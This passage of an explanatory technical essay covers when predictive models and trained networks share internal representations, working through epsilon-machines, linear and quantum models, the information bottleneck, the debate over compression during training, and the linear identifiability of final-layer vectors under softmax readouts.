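|---|---|---|
| writes 1 and stays in A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| writes 1 and moves to B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
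| writes 0 and stays in A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| writes 0 and moves to B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

State A writes a 1 with probability 0.7 in one model and 0.6 in the other, so the models are not relabelings of each other. But both give the same probability to every string of symbols. For example, both write 11 with probability 0.27 and 111 with probability 0.149. A one-state model could not match these probabilities, because its symbols would be independent and 11 would have probability 0.25. The minimum is therefore two states, and at least two different models have that many. Even for models without actions, no known method finds the smallest generator in every case.

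Uniqueness returns if we admit only predictive models, whose hidden states contain no information about future outputs beyond what the observed history provides. These include every model whose state an agent could work out from its observations as it goes along. Rosas and colleagues show that merging equivalent states in any predictive model always produces the ε-machine, extended to processes with actions. Each state of a predictive model must give the same forecast as the histories that lead to it, so merging states with equal forecasts leaves the causal states.

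Neither generator in the table is predictive. When the 70/30 model is in state A, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.7, but past outputs never justify a forecast that confident.

### Why predicting can take more memory than generating

An observer who sees only the outputs of the 70/30 model has to infer the hidden state. After a single 1, state A has probability 0.6, and the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After 11 the chance is 0.552, after 111 it is 0.555, and as the run of 1s gets longer it approaches 0.556 without ever reaching it. Because the chance is different after each of these histories, each belongs to a different causal state.

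No two infinite pasts of this process have the same predictive distribution. The chance that the next symbol is a 1 is above one half if the latest symbol is a 1 and below one half if it is a 0. Each further symbol shrinks the effect of the older ones by more than half but never removes it. A perfect predictor therefore has to store the entire past, although the generator needs only one bit of memory.

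The generator needs so little memory because it makes its own random choices and only has to store its current state. The observer cannot see those choices, so it has to track the probability that the generator is in each state, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values. Rosas and colleagues note that for larger finite models, the probabilities can form intricate fractal patterns.

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) describe an environment with a hidden bit, which an agent can either reset to a fair coin flip or hold fixed. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If a reading is wrong 10 percent of the time and the agent has seen d more 1s than 0s since the last reset, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9^d to 1. The agent can hold the bit indefinitely, so d has no upper limit,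 and predicting this two-state environment requires infinitely many causal states.

They then connect this environment to a simple controller that never holds the bit more than twice in a row. At most three readings now come from the same bit, so the odds can take only finitely many values, and a finite machine predicts the combined sequence of actions and observations perfectly. The smallest predictive model therefore depends on whether the predictor must handle any sequence of actions or only those this controller takes. A system trained on records of one agent's behavior could predict those records perfectly without containing a full model of the environment.

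### Linear and quantum models

An observer's beliefs about the hidden state are the same in the two generators up to an invertible linear map. Let D be the probability of state A minus the probability of state B, given the model and the outputs so far. After every history, D is exactly twice as large in the 60/40 model as in the 70/30 model. After a single 1, for example, D is 0.4 in the 60/40 model and 0.2 in the 70/30 model. The chance that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.5 + 0.1D in the 60/40 model and 0.5 + 0.2D in the 70/30 model, so the predictions agree.

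In a linear model, the state is a vector, each symbol multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and a weighted sum of the result gives the probability of the string so far. The entries no longer have to be probabilities. We could stretch D further, to five times its size in the 70/30 model, and the new model would still give the right probability to every string, but its "probability" of writing a 1 and moving from A to B would be −0.08. Rosas and colleagues show how linear transformations can remove redundant dimensions that merging states cannot. However, a model with negative probabilities can't be run step by step as a simulation, because we can't draw a random event with a negative probability.

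Cifuentes (2026) explains in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* that the smallest linear model is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. The argument uses an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every continuation, where each entry is the probability of the history followed by the continuation. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others as weighted sums. In a linear model, a fixed linear map turns the state vector after a history into that history's row, so the vectors need at least as many dimensions as the rank. If they have exactly that many, the map is invertible. Any two minimal models share the same table, so we can convert one model's state vectors into rows and then into the other's state vectors, which gives an invertible linear map between the models.

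This agreement is one level stricter than the agreement between ε-machines, which need only share a partition. The process with the two generators has rank 2, even though it has infinitely many causal states. Perfect prediction can still require unlimited memory, because D has to be exact, and an exact real number can encode an endless past.

Quantum models reduce the memory in a different way. Consider a coin that shows the same face as last time with probability 0.6. Its causal states are the two possible last faces, so the ε-machine stores 1 bit, but the past and future share only 0.03 bits of information. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the statistical complexity is never smaller than this shared information, and that the two are equal only if the causal state can be determined with certainty from the future. That is impossible for this coin, because any sequence of faces can follow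 either state.

*Quantum Mechanics Can Reduce the Complexity of Classical Models* (Gu, Wiesner and colleagues, 2012) shows that whenever such a gap exists, a quantum model can predict equally well with less memory than any classical predictive model. The quantum model represents the causal states by quantum states that no measurement can fully tell apart. For this coin, it needs about 0.08 bits of memory.

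### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two trained networks rarely make exactly the same predictions, so a uniqueness theorem is of little use if tiny differences in predictions can destroy the match between internal states. Cifuentes examines this problem for all three classes of models. One model approximately reduces to another if a map sends its states onto the other's so that, from matching states, the probabilities of the next output and next state differ by at most some error δ, where the largest possible error is 1. The results apply to networks only if their activations implement such models.

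Predicting a sequence does not fix a unique internal state if models are unrestricted. Cifuentes constructs a simple process for which no single model is an approximate reduction, with error below 1, of all the models that generate it exactly. Even among models of slightly different processes, there is no common reduction with error below 1/2.

Minimal linear models are stable. If a process has finite rank and a second process differs from it by at most a small ε, the smallest linear model of the second reduces to that of the first with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ is a constant that depends on the first process. But Γ can be large. For the process with the two generators, which is barely distinguishable from a fair coin, one simple way of calculating Γ gives about 114. If another process differs from this one by 0.001, the theorem guarantees a match only to within 0.23, on a scale where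 the initial state vector has length 1. The theorem also covers only minimal models. Larger linear models also reduce to the minimal one, but there is no uniform limit on how much the reduction can magnify the error.

Predictive models are more fragile than linear ones. Cifuentes gives a series of processes that come arbitrarily close to a fixed process, yet every approximate reduction between their ε-machines has an error of at least 1/2. Two processes can be almost identical and still behave very differently after one rare history. The ε-machine gives that history its own state, however unlikely it is. In the linear model, the vector for a history shrinks with its probability, so a rare history has little influence.

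ε-machines are stable again under a stricter measure of closeness, which requires the two processes to agree after every possible history, including rare ones. If the processes differ by less than half the smallest gap between any two causal states, their ε-machines match with an error no larger than that difference. For example, one process moves among three states and starts in each with probability 1/3. Its smallest gap is 1/6, so the result holds for a second process with the same transitions whose starting probabilities differ by less than 1/12. If a process has infinitely many causal states that lie arbitrarily close together, as the one with the two generators does, the smallest gap is zero and the result does not apply.

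Both theorems measure the difference between processes over sequences of every length, so a fair coin and a coin with a 0.501 chance of heads count as maximally different, because a long enough record of flips would almost certainly be enough to tell them apart. This is not a serious problem for linear models, since the argument only requires each individual string to have nearly the same probability under both processes, which is true of these two coins. The theorem for predictive models requires the processes to be close by the stricter measure, so it covers processes that start differently and then follow the same rules, but not two networks whose predictions differ slightly at every step.

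## What happens when a predictor must compress?

Log loss does not penalize a predictor for storing too much, but memory is often limited. Perfect prediction of the two-generator process takes unlimited memory, so any real predictor of it has to ignore some differences between pasts. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) treats the choice of what to ignore as an optimization problem. The solution depends on how heavily accuracy is weighted against memory, and two predictors with the same weighting can still end up with different representations.

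### The bottleneck objective

Let X be the input, Y the target, and T the representation, whose possible values we can call codewords. The predictor computes T from X alone, possibly with some randomness. Tishby and colleagues choose the probability p(t|x) of each codeword t for each input x so as to minimize

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

I(X;T), the mutual information between input and representation, is the number of bits the predictor keeps about the input. I(T;Y) is the number of bits the representation provides about the target. The number β sets how many bits of memory one bit about the target is worth. T can never contain more information about Y than about X, so if β is 1 or less, an optimal predictor can give every input the same representation and store nothing.

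Rate distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, requires someone to specify in advance how bad each error is. This is hard for speech, because nobody knows exactly which features of a sound matter for recognizing words. The information bottleneck only requires us to name the target, such as a transcript, and the measure of error follows from the objective.

To find it, we set the derivative of the objective with respect to each p(t|x) to zero, while requiring that the probabilities for each input sum to 1. This gives

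log p(t|x) = log p(t) + β Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|t) + (a term that depends only on x)

Up to another term that depends only on x, the sum over y is −D(x,t), where D(x,t) = Σ_y p(y|x) log[p(y|x)/p(y|t)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the extra log loss from using codeword t's forecast when x's own forecast is correct. With D in bits, the solution satisfies three equations:

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β·D(x,t)) / Z(x)

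p(t) = Σ_x p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each input sum to 1. An input tends to get common codewords whose forecasts are close to its own.

Each equation depends on the results of the others, so the algorithm starts from a guess and applies the equations in turn. The objective plus a constant equals I(X;T) plus β times the average of D. No step increases this sum, and it can't be negative, so its value converges. But the result can depend on the starting guess, and Tishby and colleagues note that their proof of convergence does not imply a unique solution.

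In the coin example, X is the first three flips and Y is the fourth. Suppose β is 10 and there are two codewords, "low" for sequences with zero or one head and "high" for those with two or three. Their forecasts for heads are 0.3 and 0.7. The correct forecast after a sequence with one head is 0.4, so using the "low" forecast loses 0.033 bits and using the "high" forecast loses 0.277 bits. Under the first equation, such a sequence is then assigned to "low" 84 percent of the time and to "high" 16 percent. The forecasts move to 0.317 and 0.683, and after a few more rounds they settle near 0.322 and 0.678.

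The result keeps 0.61 bits about the flips and provides 0.094 bits about the next flip. The objective falls from −0.19 for the original two groups to −0.33. Random assignment helps here because it lets the predictor store a fraction of a bit.

If both codewords had started with a forecast of 0.5, the algorithm would have changed nothing, because both would have fit every sequence equally well. Each round multiplies a small difference between the two forecasts by about β/5. When β is below 5, the difference shrinks to zero and the representation ends up storing nothing, while above 5 the difference grows. Tishby and colleagues describe such thresholds as phase transitions, at which the representation splits into more codewords.

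### One coin, several memory budgets

The table below compares five fixed groupings of the sequences and leaves out random assignment. The last column gives the values of β for which each grouping has the lowest objective of the five.

| Groups | Bits kept about the three flips | Bits about the fourth flip | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0 | 0 | below 8.4 |
| 0–1 heads; 2–3 heads | 1 | 0.119 | 8.4 to 24.6 |
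| 0 heads; 1–2 heads; 3 heads | 1.5 | 0.139 | 24.6 to 34.4 |
| Each head count separately | 2 | 0.154 | above 34.4 |
| Each sequence separately | 2.79 | 0.154 | never |

The full count requires one more bit than the two-group summary and provides 0.035 more bits of information about the next flip, so it is the better of the two when β exceeds about 28.7. At that value, however, the three-group summary is better than both.

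Equally rational predictors with different memory budgets keep different distinctions, and the coarser representation need not be a simplified version of the finer one. At β = 20, the best grouping records which face came up more often but not whether the flips were unanimous. At β = 30, it records whether the flips were unanimous but not which face came up more often when they were mixed, so neither representation can be computed from the other.

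The objective also rewards keeping information that some tasks don't need, since the two-group summary allows as many correct guesses as the count. *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations* (Silva, Tobar and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The accuracy of a series of summaries approaches the best possible if knowing the best guess would add less and less information about the target, shrinking to zero, even if the summaries still lack other information about the target.

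### Why large β leads to the minimal sufficient statistic

The equation for p(t|x) depends on the input only through its predictive distribution. HTT and TTH have the same predictive distribution, so they get the same codeword probabilities at every β, and the representation does not record the order of the flips. As β grows, the factor 2^(−β·D) concentrates each input's probability on the codewords whose forecasts are closest to its predictive distribution. If there are enough codewords, inputs with different predictive distributions eventually get different codewords.

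This also follows from the objective. Let S be the minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps H(S) bits and provides all I(X;Y) bits that the input contains about the target. If another representation provides d fewer bits about the target, it can match S on the objective only by keeping at least βd fewer bits than S. Since S keeps only H(S) bits, d is at most H(S)/β. For the coin at β = 1,000, that is 0.002 bits. As β goes to infinity, d goes to 0, so the other representation must be sufficient in the limit, and no sufficient representation keeps fewer bits than S.

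In *Optimal Causal Inference*, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) applied the bottleneck to sequences, with the past as the input and the future as the target. They proved that the optimal grouping of pasts approaches the causal states as β goes to infinity. But if there is no penalty on memory at all, every grouping that predicts perfectly is equally good, however much extra information it stores. So even a tiny penalty on memory is enough to single out the causal states.

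At smaller β, the method gives the best approximation of a given size. In one of their examples, a process repeatedly produces two fair coin flips and then a symbol that is 1 if the flips differed and 0 if they matched. Predicting the next two symbols from the previous three takes eight states. The best four-state model is a third as large, measured in bits, and captures half of the information about the future.

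A small sample also limits how many states are worth keeping, because chance patterns in it look like real information. Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a penalty for each state. For a sequence of 100 binary symbols, with the same lengths of past and future, an additional state has to provide about 0.023 bits to be worth including. For a process that never produces two 0s in a row, this correction gave the right number of states, two.

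### What the objective leaves open

The bottleneck can at best determine the partition, meaning which inputs share a representation. It cannot determine the representation's geometry, because mutual information does not change under any one-to-one map. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) points out that the bottleneck ranks a tangled representation as highly as one in which a straight line separates the classes, if a one-to-one map connects the two.

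In many classification tasks, each input has only one correct label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the trade-off between memory and prediction then degenerates. Each bit of memory can hold one full bit of information about the label, until the representation contains the whole label and more memory doesn't help. Below β = 1 it is best to store nothing, and at any finite β above 1 it is best to store exactly the label. At β = 1 all the compromises in between are equally good, including uninteresting ones such as a representation that copies the label with some fixed probability and otherwise outputs a blank.

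Kolchinsky and colleagues can reach the intermediate points by penalizing the square of I(X;T) instead. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-unit layer. At one setting, the network put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another, and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. The ten digits are about equally common, so the objective is almost the same whichever two digits get their own clusters, and there are 45 possible pairs. Networks with the same data, objective and memory budget can therefore end up with different partitions.

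This problem is less severe for language models because the preceding words usually don't determine the next one. But it returns if we look only at the training text, where most long contexts occur once and so have only one next word.

A predictor may also be unable to use everything its representation contains. Most networks compute their output from the last layer in a simple way, but mutual information includes whatever a readout could extract if it could compute any function, such as the lookup table that the code 4x₁+2x₂+x₃ needed. Dubois and colleagues therefore define sufficiency and minimality relative to a family of readouts. A representation is sufficient if some readout in the family achieves the lowest possible log loss. When each input has one correct label, a sufficient representation is also minimal if no readout in the family can tell apart inputs with the same label. Across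 562 trained networks, they found that this kind of minimality correlated strongly with performance on new data.

Restricting the readout also narrows the class of equivalent representations. With an unrestricted readout, a predictor can store the head counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 as any four different numbers. If the readout can only multiply the stored number by a constant and add another constant, the four numbers must be equally spaced and in increasing or decreasing order, because the probabilities 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 are equally spaced and in order. Any two such codes differ only by a shift and a change of scale, possibly with a reversal of direction, so the restricted readout fixes a geometry that the stored information alone does not determine.

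### Do networks compress as they train?

If training itself discarded irrelevant information, networks might approach minimal representations without an explicit penalty on memory. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks do this. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported an experiment that seemed to confirm it. Their small network first gained information about its inputs and labels, then lost information about its inputs over a longer phase. They suggested that this compression explains why networks do well on new data. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each training step from a small sample of the data.

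In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result but traced it to the network's activation function, the nonlinear step each unit applies to its input. The original network used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The compression phase disappeared with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

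The reason is how the researchers measured information. If inputs are continuous and a network adds no noise, the mutual information between inputs and activations is generally infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each unit's activation into 30 bins. As training increases a tanh unit's weights, most of its activations move into the two outermost bins, and the measured information falls toward 1 bit, even though the exact activations may still distinguish all the inputs. Saxe and colleagues also constructed linear networks that compute the same function but get different information values once one adds noise to their activations. The measured information therefore depends on the geometry of a network's activations, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

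Saxe and colleagues found no consistent link between compression and performance on new data. They saw similar compression when they trained on all the data at every step, without random sampling. Their results did support part of the original idea, since networks lost information about irrelevant inputs when only some of the inputs were relevant to the task. But the networks lost this information while learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

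### Where the dispute stands

The sharpest recent test, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026), used 375 trained networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer's information about the input is therefore finite and equals the entropy of its activation patterns. This entropy is still hard to estimate. With 10,000 test images, no estimate can exceed log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and the estimates are reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen analyzed networks with 8-bit activations in 2021, but Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate for a layer of eight such units could require around 10³⁵ samples.

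Within the reliable range, most experiments ended with at least 25 percent less information about the input than at the peak. In one network trained on MNIST, the last hidden layer ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, roughly one pattern per digit. That is close to the minimal sufficient statistic for the label. But compression did not consistently go with better accuracy. Across architectures and data sets, the rank correlation between information kept and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. A representation can shrink by losing irrelevant details or by losing information the task requires, and the total number of bits doesn't distinguish the two.

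Other researchers have tried to explain or redefine the compression phase. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects it to neural collapse, in which the representations of inputs from the same class move closer together late in training. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the information bottleneck objective and finds compression phases with five activation functions. Whether a network compresses still depends partly on how compression is defined.

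*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described in language models. The researchers followed OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish versions saved during training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), information about the preceding text first rose and then slowly fell as the models approached what Conklin and colleagues call optimal compression. The model with 1 billion parameters showed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from optimal compression.

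They also compared 47 open-weight models. The ratio of a model's information about the following text to its information about the preceding text correlated at 0.52 with its average score on six benchmarks. Models from different families ended up close to the same point on a plot of these two quantities.

This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it may seem. "Optimal" here means the two quantities are equal, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true bottleneck limit is generally stricter. They also estimate the information from stretches of at most four tokens (words or pieces of words), because longer ones rarely repeat. Two models at the same point store similar amounts of information, but they may store different information, as in the MNIST networks with different clusters.

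In a stricter sense, language models may not compress at all. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, with probability one, a standard language model gives every possible prompt a different internal state at its last token. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, random starting weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of training steps. For any two prompts, the difference between their states is then an analytic function of the weights (one that a power series describes around every point). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the probability-zero set. In billions of comparisons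 on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

The exact state therefore contains all the information in the prompt before, during and after training. It differs even between prompts that call for exactly the same predictions, so it is not a minimal sufficient statistic when such prompts exist. Conklin and colleagues can still observe compression because their method first groups activations by approximate direction, and the difference between two prompts' activations can become too small to affect the grouping but still exist. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points to language models' residual connections as an architectural reason so much information survives. These connections add a layer's input to its output, so they tend to carry information forward.

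Architecture can also cause compression that looks like a result of learning. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output. They tested layers whose filters cover more than one position in nine image networks. In seven, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variation at the first of these layers but only 10 to 40 percent at the last. The best predictor of this loss was how many dimensions of variation a layer had to fit into each output channel. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones improved recovery in some architectures and worsened it in others. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from layer sizes, so two networks of the same shape could both lose a lot of information without having learned to discard the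 same things.

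## If two networks output the same probabilities, do their internal vectors match?

If a readout can compute any function, equal predictions barely limit a representation's geometry. But most classifiers and language models compute their probabilities from the last layer in the same simple way, so equal predictions limit that layer's geometry much more. If two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, their last layers are normally related by an invertible linear map. The guarantee weakens when the probabilities are only nearly equal, and extending it to earlier layers requires strong assumptions.

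### The readout that most networks share

Let f(x) be the list of M numbers in a network's last layer when the input is x. We can call it the final vector. The network also stores M numbers g(y) for each possible label y, the label vector. In an image classifier the labels are the classes, and in a language model they are the tokens that could come next. The network's probability for a label is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

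where the sum runs over all labels y′. The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so labels whose vectors point in the same direction as the final vector get high probabilities. Some networks also add a constant to each label's score. The formula covers them too if we append a 1 to every final vector and the constant to the label vector.

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) listed the models that have this form, including ordinary classifiers, the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and some systems that learn from unlabeled images by picking the right image patch out of a set of distractors. They proved that the final vectors of all these models are identifiable up to an invertible linear map, as long as the label vectors are varied enough. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a similar result the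 same year for conditional energy-based models, a related family.

### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Suppose two networks have M units in their last layers and give the same probabilities. We write f and g for the vectors of one network and f′ and g′ for those of the other. We pick any label y₀ as a reference and divide p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x), which cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking the logarithm leaves

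log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both networks, so

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

This gives one equation per label. Now we choose M labels besides the reference and write their differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences for the other network as the columns of L′. The M equations become

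Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

where the T means that rows and columns trade places. If L has an inverse, we can solve for f(x):

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

A depends only on the label vectors, so the same matrix works for every input. If L′ also has an inverse, so does A. The label differences are multiplied by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, which keeps every dot product the same.

The diversity condition requires that we can choose M labels for which L and L′ have inverses, which means that no label difference in the set is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a final vector of 768 entries. Roeder and colleagues point out that with enough labels, randomly chosen label vectors satisfy the condition with probability one. But a classifier with 512 units in its last layer and only ten classes can't satisfy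 it, because ten labels give only nine differences.

For the three-flip coin, one unit in the last layer is enough. The log-odds of heads on the fourth flip are −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39 after zero, one, two and three heads. Every perfect one-unit network of this form must store these four numbers, possibly multiplied by a common factor (and shifted by a common amount, if the network adds constants to the scores). The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 would not work because the log-odds are not equally spaced. They did work for a readout that computed the probability itself as a weighted sum, so the geometry depends on the readout as well as on the data.

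The derivation also limits what the last layer can contain. Multiplying the log-ratios by (Lᵀ)⁻¹ recovers f(x), so two inputs with the same predictive distribution must have the same final vector. If the network predicts perfectly, its last layer is minimal sufficient, although log loss does not reward minimality. Under the diversity condition, every direction in the last layer affects the predicted probabilities, so none can hold surplus information. Nikolaou and colleagues show that different prompts produce different states, which then implies that a language model's probabilities also differ, at least slightly, between any two prompts.

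### What the linear map leaves open

Suppose a network's final vectors for three inputs a, b and c are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and its vectors for the labels red, green and blue are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). We build a second network by multiplying the first coordinate of each input's final vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of each label's vector by ten, so b moves to (10, 0) and green moves to (0.1, 0).

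| Input | Original final vector | Stretched final vector | Probability of red, green, blue (both networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| b | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| c | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |

The probabilities are the same because the factors of ten cancel in every dot product. But the nearest neighbor of a is b in the original network, at distance 1, and c in the stretched one, at distance 2. A similarity score based on nearest neighbors would therefore register a difference between these networks, even though their outputs are identical.

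Invertible linear maps preserve some of the structure that researchers look for in language models. For example, the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that two steps between label vectors are parallel, in the directions that affect the output, exactly when one pair's log-odds are a fixed multiple of the other pair's in every context. This depends only on the probabilities, so under the diversity condition, either all networks with the same probabilities have the parallel steps or none do.

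Similarly, if a weighted sum of the entries in one network's final vector indicates whether a text is in English, some weighted sum of the entries in the other's indicates it equally well. So if two networks output the same probabilities, we can read off the same properties linearly from both, but which inputs have vectors close together can differ between them.

### When the readout ignores some directions

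In the classifier with ten classes and 512 units, the nine label differences span at most nine dimensions. The other 503 or more have no effect on the probabilities, so the network can encode anything in them, such as the time of day the photo was taken. Two such networks could give identical probabilities even if no linear map connects their full final vectors.

For this case, Marconato and colleagues isolate the part of the final vectors that affects the dot products, and do the same for the label vectors. Two networks give the same probabilities if and only if these parts are related by invertible linear maps that preserve the dot products. The relevant parts must have the same number of dimensions, but the last layers can have different widths. A network with 768 units in its last layer and one with 1,600 can therefore give the same distribution, and if they do, their relevant parts are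 linearly related and have at most 768 dimensions. The rest of the vectors can differ in arbitrary, nonlinear ways.

The theorem assumes that both networks have the same list of labels, so it does not directly cover language models that split text into different tokens. Marconato and colleagues also note that the exponential function is never zero, so a network of this form gives every text a nonzero probability. If some texts never occur, no such network can match the true distribution exactly, and two good networks may approximate it in different ways.

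### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how closely the networks' last layers match. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations as strongly correlated as possible. An average correlation of 1 means the representations are identical up to a linear map.

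In small classifiers with two units in the last layer and 18 classes, the average correlation rose close to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained on image patches, the correlation increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the four models have last layers of different widths and do not give the same probabilities.

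Two networks can output very close probabilities and still have very different representations, if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or extra log loss. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that however small a divergence we demand, there are two networks that achieve it and whose final vectors are far from any linear match.

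The construction gives all label vectors the same length but different directions, and places each input's final vector closest in direction to the vector of its most likely label. In a second network, the directions are shuffled among the labels, and each cluster of inputs moves with its label. As the label vectors grow longer, both networks put nearly all the probability on the same label for each input, so the divergence between their outputs shrinks toward zero while the final vectors stay the same.

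| Length of label vectors | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Very unlikely labels barely affect the divergence, but they matter as much as likely ones in the log-ratios used to derive the linear map. Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of almost 1 for the same photo. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The divergence is only about 0.00001 bits, but the log-odds of "dog" against "truck" are 6.9 in one network and −6.9 in the other. So if each input has only one correct label, two networks can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible log loss and still have very different last layers. Nielsen and colleagues expect the same problem in language models, since often only a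 few next tokens are plausible.

We recover a guarantee if we compare log-probabilities directly. For each label, the "log-likelihood variance distance" rescales each network's log-probabilities by how much the label's log-odds against the reference vary across inputs. It then measures how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled values varies across inputs, and takes the largest result over all labels. It also makes the same comparison with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. If this distance is at most ε, and a somewhat stronger version of the diversity condition holds, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. In the counterexample above, the distance stays at about 1.32 while the divergence goes to zero.

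The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). With two units (M = 2), ε must be below 0.25, which is demanding but possible. With the 768 units of the smallest GPT-2, it must be below about 0.00065, even for labels to which the networks assign almost no probability. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight, and in their experiments dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound.

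They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, with only two units in the last layer. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The average canonical correlation between the two runs was 0.55, although their test losses were nearly the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. But their predictions differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1. The pair therefore shows that networks can perform about equally well with different representations, but not that they can do so while outputting similar probabilities. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions probably also makes such reorderings more likely than in a wider layer.

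In a simpler task with points in a plane, they trained networks with 16 to 256 units per hidden layer and kept those with over 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. The theorem doesn't require this, so the result is evidence about how training affects larger networks.

### Earlier layers

The derivation above does not apply to the layers before the last, where most of a network's computation happens, because the path from their representations to the label scores is not linear. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that these earlier layers are nearly identifiable under certain conditions. The allowed maps are even more restricted than for the last layer, and include only rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve all distances.

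The proof treats everything after the chosen layer as a single function, which we can call the decoder. Suppose two trained networks have the same outputs. If the decoders are one-to-one, we can send an intermediate vector of one network forward to the output and then backward through the other network's decoder, which gives the other network's vector for the same input. Now suppose that neither decoder stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L. The combined map then changes distances by at most a factor of (1 + L)². A theorem from geometry guarantees that a map that nearly preserves distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly. The remaining mismatch is at most

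c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two of the network's intermediate vectors and c depends on the number of dimensions.

The assumption about distances rules out stretching one axis of an intermediate layer tenfold, because the decoder would have to shrink that axis tenfold to compensate. But the assumption has to be very strict before the bound is useful. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the bound on the mismatch is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the decoder can change local distances by no more than about 0.14 percent. Nelson and colleagues argue that common training techniques, such as penalizing large weights, push networks toward preserving distances, but they acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

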